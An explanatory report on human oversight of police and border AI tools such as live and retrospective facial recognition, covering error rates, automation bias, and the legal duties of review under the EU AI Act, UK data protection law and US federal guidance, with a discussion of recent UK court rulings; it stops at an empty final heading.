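# Human supervision of AI used by police and border authorities, and the legal powers supervisors need

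## What the tools do and where humans supervise them

Police forces and border authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, estimate which people pose a risk, screen travellers and visa applicants, and draft paperwork. All of these tools make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a police stop, an arrest or a refused visa for someone who did nothing wrong. The usual safeguard is human supervision, in which a person approves the use of the tool, checks its output, or inspects the records later. Some supervisors work for the authority that uses the tool, and others work for independent oversight bodies.

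UK police already run more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, the Home Office reported in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (December 2025). BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025. Ten forces in England and Wales had used live cameras, according to the consultation. By July 2026 the home secretary put the number at around 18 of 43, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

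### The families of tool

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police watchlist holds about 17,000 people, mostly from custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). If a face resembles one on the list closely enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to approach the person. If there is no alert, the system deletes the image at once.

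Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event to try to identify an unknown person in a picture from CCTV or a phone. The software searches a database of people police have arrested and returns a list of candidates. According to the National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, one setting controls how many of the top matches the search returns, and another controls how similar a face must be to appear. The Metropolitan Police says a human always reviews a match from its retrospective system.

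Officer-operated facial recognition is a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and check the face against custody images without taking the person to a police station. Only two forces were using it at the time of the consultation, and the Metropolitan Police has planned a six-month trial with a small number of trained users.

Police risk-scoring software combines records about a person, such as arrests or earlier reports, into a number or band that estimates how likely that person is to offend or come to harm. A reviewer can check a face match by judging whether two pictures show the same person, but has no equivalent check for a risk score because it concerns something that has not happened yet.

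Traveller and visa screening compares a person's details with records and risk rules, and reports a hit when something matches. In *Automating Authority*, a critical study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) found that eu-LISA, which runs the EU's policing and migration databases, is building algorithmic tools to profile travellers. The EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool that helps identify an asylum seeker's nationality from the way they speak. Police and border uses also overlap. For example, the UK government intends to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

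AI drafting tools turn a recording or an officer's notes into a draft statement, crime record or case file, which the officer should correct before signing. The Home Office wants AI to take on tasks including case files, crime recording, translation and transcription, and claims that this will free six million policing hours a year (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, 2026). Errors in a draft can be hard to notice because they trigger no alert and the text around them is plausible.

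### An invented case

Suppose that police park a camera van outside a railway station and use a watchlist of 18,000 images. About 11,000 people walk past during the afternoon. The system gives the face of one of them, Daniel, a similarity score of 57 against the custody photograph of a man wanted for burglary, and reports an alert. An officer in the van glances at the two pictures and radios colleagues, who stop Daniel, although he is not the wanted man.

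The alert about him is a false positive, meaning that he is not the person police are looking for. The system flagged him because police had set the threshold, the score above which it reports an alert, at 55. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a commercial algorithm set at 55 with 18,000 images on the watchlist found 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of everyone else. At those rates, Daniel's afternoon should produce roughly two false positives. The false positive rate falls in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so with 1,800 images only about one such afternoon in five would produce any.

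The 1 in 5,700 figure is uncertain because the laboratory scaled it down from a run with 180,000 images, in which only three of its 401 volunteers set off a false alert. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. At 61 and above, the test produced no false alerts, and Daniel would not have been falsely flagged. At 50, the laboratory rated the algorithm not equitable, because false alerts fell unevenly across demographic groups and the worst-affected group's rate exceeded 1 in 1,000.

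Setting the threshold high can make the system miss people it is meant to find. Ten minutes after Daniel, the real burglar walks past looking down at his phone and scores 52, too low to trigger an alert. This is a false negative, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, calls a missed alert. The College lists the height of the threshold among the causes. Even at 55, the laboratory's test missed 11% of the listed people who passed. No setting avoids both errors, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many people like Daniel to stop for each listed person found.

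Published error rates can mislead because they use different denominators. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from the three million faces it scanned, a rate of 0.0003%. South West Londoner reports from the force's deployment records that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 0.56% only makes sense as a share of alerts, since 0.56% of three million faces would be nearly 17,000 false alerts. The rate per face matters more to a member of the public, but the rate per alert matters more to the reviewer, the officer who checks an output before anyone acts on it, because the reviewer sees only alerts.

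A rate of 0.56% means about one false alert in every 180. An officer in 2020 had good reason to distrust the machine, but one in 2025 may work many shifts without seeing it fail. That encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that live alerts change whom officers find suspicious, in ways that weaken the human check. In rubber-stamping, the reviewer goes through the form of approving outputs without assessing them. The log would show the same approval whether the officer in Daniel's van looked hard at the two pictures and was swayed by the alert, or barely looked.

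### Three points at which a human can step in

An authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above for live deployments in England and Wales, must approve the deployment before anyone switches the camera on. The officer decides whether what police expect to gain at this station justifies scanning 11,000 people, and whether the watchlist and threshold are right for the deployment. These decisions, made hours before Daniel left home, partly determined whether he would be stopped.

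Two recent trials suggest that much depends on that decision. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reported that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces over six months and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Checking individual alerts more carefully would not have closed the gap in arrests.

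A reviewer checks the tool's output before officers act on it. Daniel's reviewer must ask whether he is the man in the photograph and, if he is, what his place on the watchlist allows an officer to do. People tend to forget the second question, but a correct match is not automatically a ground for arrest. Reuters watched a deployment in central London where officers approached a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

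The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts give limited evidence of how well human review works. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Comparing the images therefore prevented at most four of ten possible stops, and officers resolved the other six cases by talking to people in the street. That may be acceptable, since a short conversation is also a check, and the force says none of the ten alerts led to an arrest. But it depends on officers being willing to believe the person they stop. In February 2024, officers were unwilling to believe Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system had wrongly matched. They held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he showed them several identity documents, South West Londoner reports.

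The third point is inspection afterwards. The inspector looks at Daniel's stop alongside hundreds of others, because no one can tell from a single alert whether the error was isolated or one that the system, or the way officers use it, keeps producing. Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is a fair reply, but the small sample is also a reason to keep counting over more years and more forces.

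Inspection is also the only one of the three points at which anyone can discover that the system missed someone on the watchlist, because a false negative produces no output to review. The College of Policing describes one remedy, a "Blue Watchlist" of police officers and staff who walk through the crowd so that the force can count how many of them the system finds. This tests the camera and the software. The force needs a separate test of whether the officer in the van would notice a wrong match.

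### Supervisors inside and outside the authority

The authorising officer and the reviewer both work for the police, and the first inspector may too if the force audits itself. Insiders can act within seconds and see the case file, but they share the force's interest in arrests and may not know enough about the tool. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024), which draws on interviews with German police, found that investigators often did not understand how the systems worked, while data analysts lacked the details of the investigation they needed to judge whether a result mattered. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it is not obvious which group could provide it alone.

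A supervisory body is outside the authority and is responsible by law for overseeing its use of these tools. In Daniel's case, it would ask whether the force had the right to run the deployment and whether the force's own checks were real. Several UK bodies share this work, including the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the police complaints watchdog and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The government plans an independent body with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

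Outside bodies mostly get involved at the inspection stage. Winson reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Outside bodies could also be involved earlier. The Home Office consulted on whether some uses should need an independent body's permission in advance.

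An outsider's findings depend heavily on what the authority discloses. Police use the national retrospective search thousands of times a week. Tests of its algorithm produced false positive rates of 5.5% for black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Yet the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that the regulator had only just learned of the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

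### Speed against scrutiny

A check that is slow enough to find errors may defeat the purpose of the tool, while one that is fast enough to keep up may miss them all. Daniel is walking away from the camera. If the officer in the van spends five minutes comparing the two photographs, Daniel will be gone, and so would a burglar whom the system had matched correctly. If the officer takes three seconds, it is hard to see what the check adds to the similarity score. Retrospective searches rarely need checking within seconds, because the picture will still be there tomorrow, but there are 25,000 of them a month, more than 800 a day, and each careful comparison takes a trained person's time. At a border, officers have to check quickly enough to keep the queue moving. Checking AI-drafted paperwork uses up some of the hours the Home Office hopes to free, because an officer who wants to be sure that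 a draft matches an interview has to listen to the interview again.

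## Finding out which legal duty of human review applies

The amount of human review the law requires depends on the country, the tool, whether the tool's output is the decision or only informs one, and whether an exemption applies. The same face match may need confirmation from two officers in one EU country but only one in another. UK law allows some automated police decisions to take effect before a human has reviewed them.

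### Four questions to ask about a tool

Which duty applies depends first on the country and the purpose of the work. In the EU, the AI Act covers both police and border authorities. Police work also falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law that each member state had to write into its own statutes. A border authority is doing police work when it checks a traveller against a list of wanted criminals, but usually not when it decides a visa application. Under Article 9 of the directive, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to other kinds of work. UK data protection law has a similar split. The US rules described below bind federal agencies, such as the FBI and Customs and Border Protection, but not city or state police.

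The AI Act attaches its duties of human oversight to high-risk AI systems, so the next question is whether the tool is one. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk areas, which include biometrics, law enforcement and migration, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Remote biometric identification is on the list. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This definition covers live and retrospective facial recognition, but not a passport gate that only confirms that a traveller is the person in the passport. The officer's phone app is a harder case, because someone who agrees to look into the phone arguably takes an active part. Software that drafts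 witness statements has no obvious place in Annex III.

A system in a listed area may still fall outside the high-risk category, because providers can take their own systems out of it through a self-assessment process, which Jones and Lanneau criticise. Before buying a system, an authority should ask the provider in writing whether it has done this.

Data protection rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision is in effect fully automated, but the AI Act's oversight duties also cover systems that only give an officer information or a recommendation, as nearly all police and border tools do.

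The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. On a plain reading, the Act still covers a face database that counter-terrorism officers share with a burglary squad, because its use is not exclusively for national security. The Act also exempts authorities of non-EU countries that use AI under law enforcement agreements with the EU, if those countries provide adequate safeguards. Jones and Lanneau object that people outside the EU get no protection, even though some EU systems are aimed at them. That is a fair complaint about a visa applicant's own rights, but the authority handling the application is in the EU and still has the duties of a deployer, the organisation that uses a system.

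### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly imposes duties on the provider, the organisation that supplies the system. The provider must either build oversight measures into the product or identify measures that the police force or border authority can carry out itself. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do.

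Item (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. For the officer in the van who received the alert about Daniel, this would include knowing how many false positives to expect in an afternoon at the chosen settings, not just a headline accuracy figure.

Item (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five items because an officer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The item does not require the provider to show that an on-screen warning or an hour of training helps officers catch more errors.

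Item (c) is to interpret the output correctly. Daniel's similarity score of 57 does not mean there was a 57% chance that he was the burglar. An officer who reads it that way has misunderstood the output, even if the match later turns out to be right.

Item (d) is the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A standing order to stop everyone who triggers an alert would defeat this. A screen that lets officers accept an alert with one tap, but requires them to send a supervisor a written explanation to reject it, would also defeat this, though less visibly.

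Item (e) is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. This is useful for a live camera that has begun producing repeated false alerts. It is little help with a retrospective search, which has finished before the reviewer sees the list of candidates. The reviewer then needs a way to stop colleagues from acting on the list.

Two qualifications weaken the whole list. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider must enable overseers to use them but need not make sure that anyone does. A provider could therefore comply fully even if the officer in the van approved every alert without looking at it.

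### Who the overseers must be

Article 26(2) requires the police or border authority, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An officer can complete the training and still be bad at comparing faces, so attendance records do not prove competence. A junior analyst who spots a wrong match but cannot hold up an arrest has competence without authority. The natural reading of "support" includes enough time, although the article does not mention time.

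The Act sets no required qualification, minimum training hours or maximum caseload. Article 26(3) expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Anyone drafting national rules or a force policy has to supply those details, or the force will interpret the duty to suit itself.

Article 26(2) refers to overseers in the plural, so the authority can divide the work. A police force could close the knowledge gap that Brandner and Louban found by pairing an investigator with a data analyst, provided one of them has the power to overrule the AI system.

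Supervisors' powers must cover use of the whole system as well as its individual outputs. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when officers use it as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. A force cannot meet this duty in time if nobody in it has the rank to suspend the system.

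### The two-person rule and its exception

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" should rule out a countersignature by a colleague who has already heard that the first officer is sure. How much a second reviewer reduces error depends on how independent the two reviewers are.

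The next sentence of Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are the main users of these systems, so the exception could cover most of the cases where the rule might matter.

The exemption applies only if the law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A police chief who is short of staff cannot decide this in an internal memo, and if a country's law does not address the question, the two-person rule still applies there. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article refers to "specific" law enforcement or border control scenarios, but the article itself names whole fields of work, so a legislature could try to exempt all police use. A narrower law would be easier to defend, because the case for an exemption is much stronger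 for live alerts than for retrospective searches, which are seldom as urgent.

An exemption also leaves the other duties in place. Article 14(4) and Article 26(2) continue to apply, and under Article 26(10) police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a retrospective system. One competent person is the minimum. (Article 26(10), like Article 5 for live systems, also contains rules on approval in advance.)

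### When the EU duties begin

These oversight duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. Legal 500 points out that the new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so authorities should not plan for another delay.

The Act allows more time for systems already in use. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A police force that installed a face search system in 2025 and does not significantly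 change its design could therefore run it for almost four more years without meeting Article 14.

The later date may also apply to new purchases. According to Legal 500, design changes are judged by type and model under the recitals. That appears to mean that a force buying a product in 2028 could rely on the later date if the same model was already on sale in 2026. A buyer can avoid this problem by making compliance with Articles 14 and 26 a term of the contract.

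The large EU databases for borders, visas and policing have the latest compliance date. Article 111 requires AI components of those databases that go into service before 2 August 2027 to comply by 31 December 2030. The European Commission's FAQ describes this as the date from which the Act will apply to them, but it is the deadline for completing the work needed to comply. Nothing binding on human oversight applies before then. However, the Act's outright prohibitions already apply to the databases, and the periodic evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account, so Jones and Lanneau slightly overstate the arrangement when they call it a total exemption until 2030.

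### Decisions by machine alone: the Law Enforcement Directive

Until those dates, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the main rule on human review for EU police. Member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise such decisions by law if that law provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify someone, unless suitable measures protect the person. Profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data is prohibited outright.

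The word "solely" is a problem because, if any human involvement took a decision outside Article 11, a force could comply by having an officer press a button. The article contains no test of whether the officer thought about the case, and no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements of competence and authority.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR when the lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR rule is worded much like Article 11, so someone could make a similar argument against a police risk score that officers almost always follow, but the question is not settled for policing. For air passengers, the same court has separately required a human to review each automated hit.

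### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK policing

Section 50A of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, in the chapter *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision that someone merely rubber-stamps is therefore automated in law. The section covers significant decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect on the person concerned or a similarly significant adverse effect. Parliament added it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance for law enforcement agencies updated in June 2026, confirms that all the data protection provisions of the 2025 Act now apply.

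The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful. It requires anyone judging this to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and it allows ministers to declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not qualify. A force should therefore check for new regulations before relying on its own definition.

The 2025 Act also generally allows UK police to take significant decisions by machine alone, provided they apply safeguards. Previously, they could do so only if a law required or authorised it, which is still the position under the EU directive. The UK government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, lists the safeguards as telling people about the decision, letting them make representations and challenge it, and letting them obtain human intervention. Automated decisions that involve sensitive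 data are still prohibited unless they have a specific legal basis or the person's explicit consent, according to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

Police can also set the safeguards aside for limited reasons, such as protecting national security or avoiding the obstruction of an inquiry. This follows the government's account of the exemption, which is safer to rely on than Kennedys' description of it as applying where the relevant law lacks the safeguards. Police who use the exemption must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The affected person may never know that the decision was automated, so this may be the only check. Reviewing a decision only after it has taken effect may be tolerable when software has frozen a payment that police can release the next day, but much less so when someone has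 already spent a night in a cell.

### US federal agencies and their waivers

The US has no general statute comparable to the AI Act. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights or safety. A system stays in this category even if an officer signs off the result, because the test is how much the decision relies on the output.

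The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, and human oversight and intervention suited to the use. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, be able to get timely human review and to appeal. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The agency has to track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary. These requirements limit the use of waivers, but the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it, and a border agency could apply the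 phrase "critical agency operations" to much of its work. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. It is also an instruction within the executive branch, so OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum.

### A person who must act and a person who can intervene

These laws rely on two kinds of human involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose contribution is necessary for the process to produce any decision from a person outside the process who can prevent or change its result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. An officer is a gate if the computer acts only after the officer approves, and a switch if the computer acts unless the officer vetoes it within ten seconds.

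The difference is clearest when the officer does nothing. If the law requires an officer to approve each stop, nobody is stopped, but if it only requires that an officer be able to intervene, everyone the system flags is stopped.

Baum and Laux nevertheless argue that a well-designed switch can protect people better than a gate. They think the natural reading of the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions is that it requires a gate, and an officer who clicks "approve" all day provides one. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which means someone prepared, informed and able to step in.

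The claim is plausible, but the argument for it is conceptual and compares a switch that works well with a gate that works badly. Baum and Laux cite an experimental study by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even though a human formally had to decide. The study is evidence that gates fail, but not that switches work. Baum and Laux acknowledge that watching a process without taking part in it demands sustained attention from people who have little to keep them engaged.

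If both people do their jobs properly, each protects better against a different kind of error. The officer at the gate was best placed to prevent a single wrong match such as Daniel's. A threshold that is too low is easier to spot in a month's totals, and the person who reads those totals could raise the threshold for every later deployment.

The two-person rule makes it harder to read Article 14 as a law about switches. Article 14(5) requires two compulsory sign-offs, and each is a gate under Baum and Laux's own definition. The Act thus combines both kinds of involvement for biometric identification, which seems right. A stop, an arrest or a refusal of entry is hard to reverse, so a person should approve it first, and a different person should have the power to change the settings that produce those outcomes. When the frontline officer has to fill both roles, Baum and Laux similarly recommend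 an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, who has the distance that the officer lacks.

### One face search under each regime

Suppose a shop's camera records a man breaking in at night. The next morning, a detective runs the image through a retrospective search of custody photographs, and the software returns ten candidates. The detective picks the top one, and officers arrest him at home. The table shows what each regime requires after the software returns the list and before officers make the arrest.

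| Where the search takes place | What people must do before the arrest | How the duty can fall away |
|---|---|---|
| EU police, new system first marketed after 2 December 2027 | Two competent people separately confirm the identification, and the arrest may not rest solely on the search | EU or national law can find the two-person rule disproportionate; one competent person must remain |
| EU police, system already in use | The decision may not be based solely on automated processing | National law can authorise automated decisions with safeguards; AI Act duties arrive by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
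| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | The data protection rule for the task applies | AI Act duties arrive by 31 December 2030 |
| UK police | Someone must be meaningfully involved in the decision to arrest | A specific legal basis or explicit consent can permit a solely automated decision using biometric data |
| US federal agency | Trained staff must be able to oversee and intervene, if the match is a principal basis for the arrest | The agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver |

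The detective's conduct matters most in the UK. If she compared the faces feature by feature and checked where the man was that night, her involvement was meaningful and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. If she forwarded the top name simply because it ranked first, the arrest was arguably a solely automated decision using biometric data, which is unlawful without a specific legal basis or the man's consent. A signature alone would not show which of these she did, so a UK force needs a record of what the reviewer looked at and why she was satisfied with the match.

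In the EU the outcome depends more on when the force acquired its software. In 2028, a force with a new system could need two reviewers for a search that a force in a neighbouring city can run on a 2025 system without them. This difference could last until 2030, but member states can remove it sooner. Article 26(10) allows them to pass stricter laws on retrospective biometric identification, and the Law Enforcement Directive sets a minimum that national law can exceed. A country could therefore already require two people to check every face match before an arrest, whether the system is old or new.

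## Authorising a deployment or search, in ordinary and urgent cases

Whoever authorises a live facial recognition deployment decides whether passers-by are scanned. A reviewer can reject a wrong match, but only after the camera has scanned everyone who walked past. In England and Wales, a senior police officer normally authorises the deployment. EU law requires approval from a judge or an independent authority. Both systems let police start in an emergency and seek approval afterwards.

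### What to write down before the camera goes on

The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 on live facial recognition is a detailed model for a written authorisation. The High Court rejected a challenge to it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), and the judgment describes its contents at length. An officer who wants a deployment fills in one part of a form, and the authorising officer fills in the other. The applicant must also supply assessments of the likely effects on the community, equality and data protection. Daniel's afternoon outside the railway station shows what such a form needs to contain.

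The London policy permits live facial recognition for policing a crime hotspot, protecting a public event or critical national infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. At a hotspot, the purpose must be to find people on the watchlist, so "reducing crime at the station" would not be enough.

The applicant must name the main types of offence at a crime hotspot, because these types help determine who goes on the watchlist. The permitted types range from terrorism to theft and property damage, so naming one does not show that the harm is serious. The applicant should also state on the form what harm police expect to prevent. In a Home Office survey, 88% of respondents accepted live facial recognition for terrorist activity, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour.

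**Place and duration.** A crime hotspot in London is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Cameras can also cover access routes within about 300 metres. The authorisation form should give start and finish times and mention anything nearby that makes scanning more intrusive, such as a clinic, a place of worship or the route of a demonstration.

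The officer should record why each category of person is on the watchlist for this station on this day. In London, local suspects can be listed only if their suspected offence matches the hotspot's offence types. People suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts and certain supervised offenders can be listed for any crime hotspot. The force's lists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, and Holgate and Farbey accepted that some lists of identical size may have been the same list used in different places. An officer who receives a standard list has little say in who is sought, so the form should identify the version of the list.

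The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, 0.62 for part of July, and 0.64 from 25 July. (Daniel's score of 57 is on a different scale.) From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. The new policy took effect on 11 September, and none of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was false. The earlier rate would have produced nine or ten false alerts. The higher threshold is a more likely cause than the new paperwork, but the two changes came too close together to be sure. An inspector can investigate such questions only if each form records the threshold.

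**Less intrusive alternatives.** Under the London policy, officers should not authorise a deployment if a less intrusive method could achieve the same objective. The form should give reasons specific to the case, because "other methods are insufficient" could be written on any form. For example, if police have an address for the burglar they confused with Daniel, the form should record whether officers have visited it.

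The officer in tactical command of a London deployment has "absolute discretion" to suspend or end it. The authorising officer can make that power more useful by stating when to use it, such as after a second false alert, when a protest reaches the camera, or as soon as police find the only person they are looking for.

### What the courts have said about officers' discretion

The main British precedent is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Ed Bridges argued that the force's use of live facial recognition breached his right to privacy. The court agreed that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where cameras could go.

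The force could list people suspected of an offence or wanted on a warrant, which the court regarded as objective criteria. But it could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. It had no criteria for choosing locations. General data protection law could not fill these gaps, according to Holgate and Farbey's summary of the case. The court left the force to write its own criteria, but said its policy should require unmatched faces to be deleted automatically and almost immediately.

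Bridges lost a separate argument that the deployments were disproportionate. The court considered that the effect on a passer-by who was not on the list and was not stopped was negligible, and that it did not carry more weight simply because thousands of others had the same experience.

The challenge to the Metropolitan Police came from Shaun Thompson, whose wrongful stop is described earlier, and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The system had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The force settled his claim about the stop, which happened under an older policy. The judgment of 21 April 2026 therefore concerned only whether the new policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras.

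Holgate and Farbey ruled against the claimants, holding that a broad power is lawful if clear rules prevent officers from using it on a whim. The policy's rules on purpose, watchlists and locations worked together, and every deployment needed a proportionality assessment. The claimants objected that "operational experience" could help to define a crime hotspot, but the judges said the phrase meant the force's accumulated knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates, and not one officer's hunch.

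The claimants also offered reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who had calculated how much of London the policy opened to cameras. The judges refused to admit the reports. They said that even if his figures of 85% or 62% of the city were right, the size of the area did not show that officers could choose locations arbitrarily.

That is a sound answer on arbitrariness, but the policy still does little to limit the total number of deployments, because a test based on the top quarter always produces hotspots, however low crime falls. The claimants did not challenge the use of quartiles or argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court decided neither point.

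The judges reasoned that if a watchlist can be used to locate some people, adding others causes innocent passers-by no more intrusion. This is harder to accept, because false positives rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as test results cited in the judgment confirm. Most passers-by would notice no difference, but someone like Daniel might be stopped because of the extra names.

The ruling may not be final. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, published on the day of the judgment, said that Thompson was seeking to appeal and asked for donations to fund the appeal. For now, a force that copies London's criteria has a good answer to the objection that its officers have too much discretion, but it could still lose a case about a particular deployment if scanning that crowd was disproportionate.

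### Who approves a planned deployment or search

According to the Home Office, College of Policing guidance is that an officer of at least superintendent rank should authorise live facial recognition in writing. In London, a group chaired by a more senior officer first decides which hotspots get the equipment, and everyone involved in both decisions works for the police.

Home Office staff run searches of passport and immigration photographs for the police. Before each search, they must be satisfied that it is in the public interest, likely to work and proportionate, that less intrusive options have been exhausted, and that they can lawfully share the results. Someone outside the force can therefore refuse a search, although the Home Office is also the department responsible for policing.

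Article 5 of the EU AI Act starts from a ban. Since February 2025, police have not been allowed to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for missing persons or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
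- finding a suspect or offender in a case involving an offence listed in Annex II of the Act and punishable by at least four years in prison

Each member state must pass a law to adopt any of these exceptions it wants, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.

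Daniel's deployment could not have met these conditions. Burglary is not in Annex II. Also, outside terrorism cases, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, which rules out a general watchlist of 18,000 images.

Article 26(10) requires approval for retrospective searches when police conduct a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, except when they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The detective who searched custody photographs for the face of an unknown shop burglar would not need approval, but she would need it if she later searched a month of station footage to trace the man's movements.

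These searches can be approved by a judge or by an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) does not say that the administrative authority must be independent. A country could arguably choose an office within its interior ministry, so national law should expressly require independence. The approval requirement takes effect with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, subject to the longer deadlines for older systems.

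Judges in the UK already approve some surveillance, but not the overt use of facial recognition. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, before issuing a warrant to intercept someone's communications. The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. Under a similar system for facial recognition, a superintendent would still decide whether to authorise a deployment, but a judge would have to approve the decision before the camera started.

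### Starting first and seeking approval afterwards

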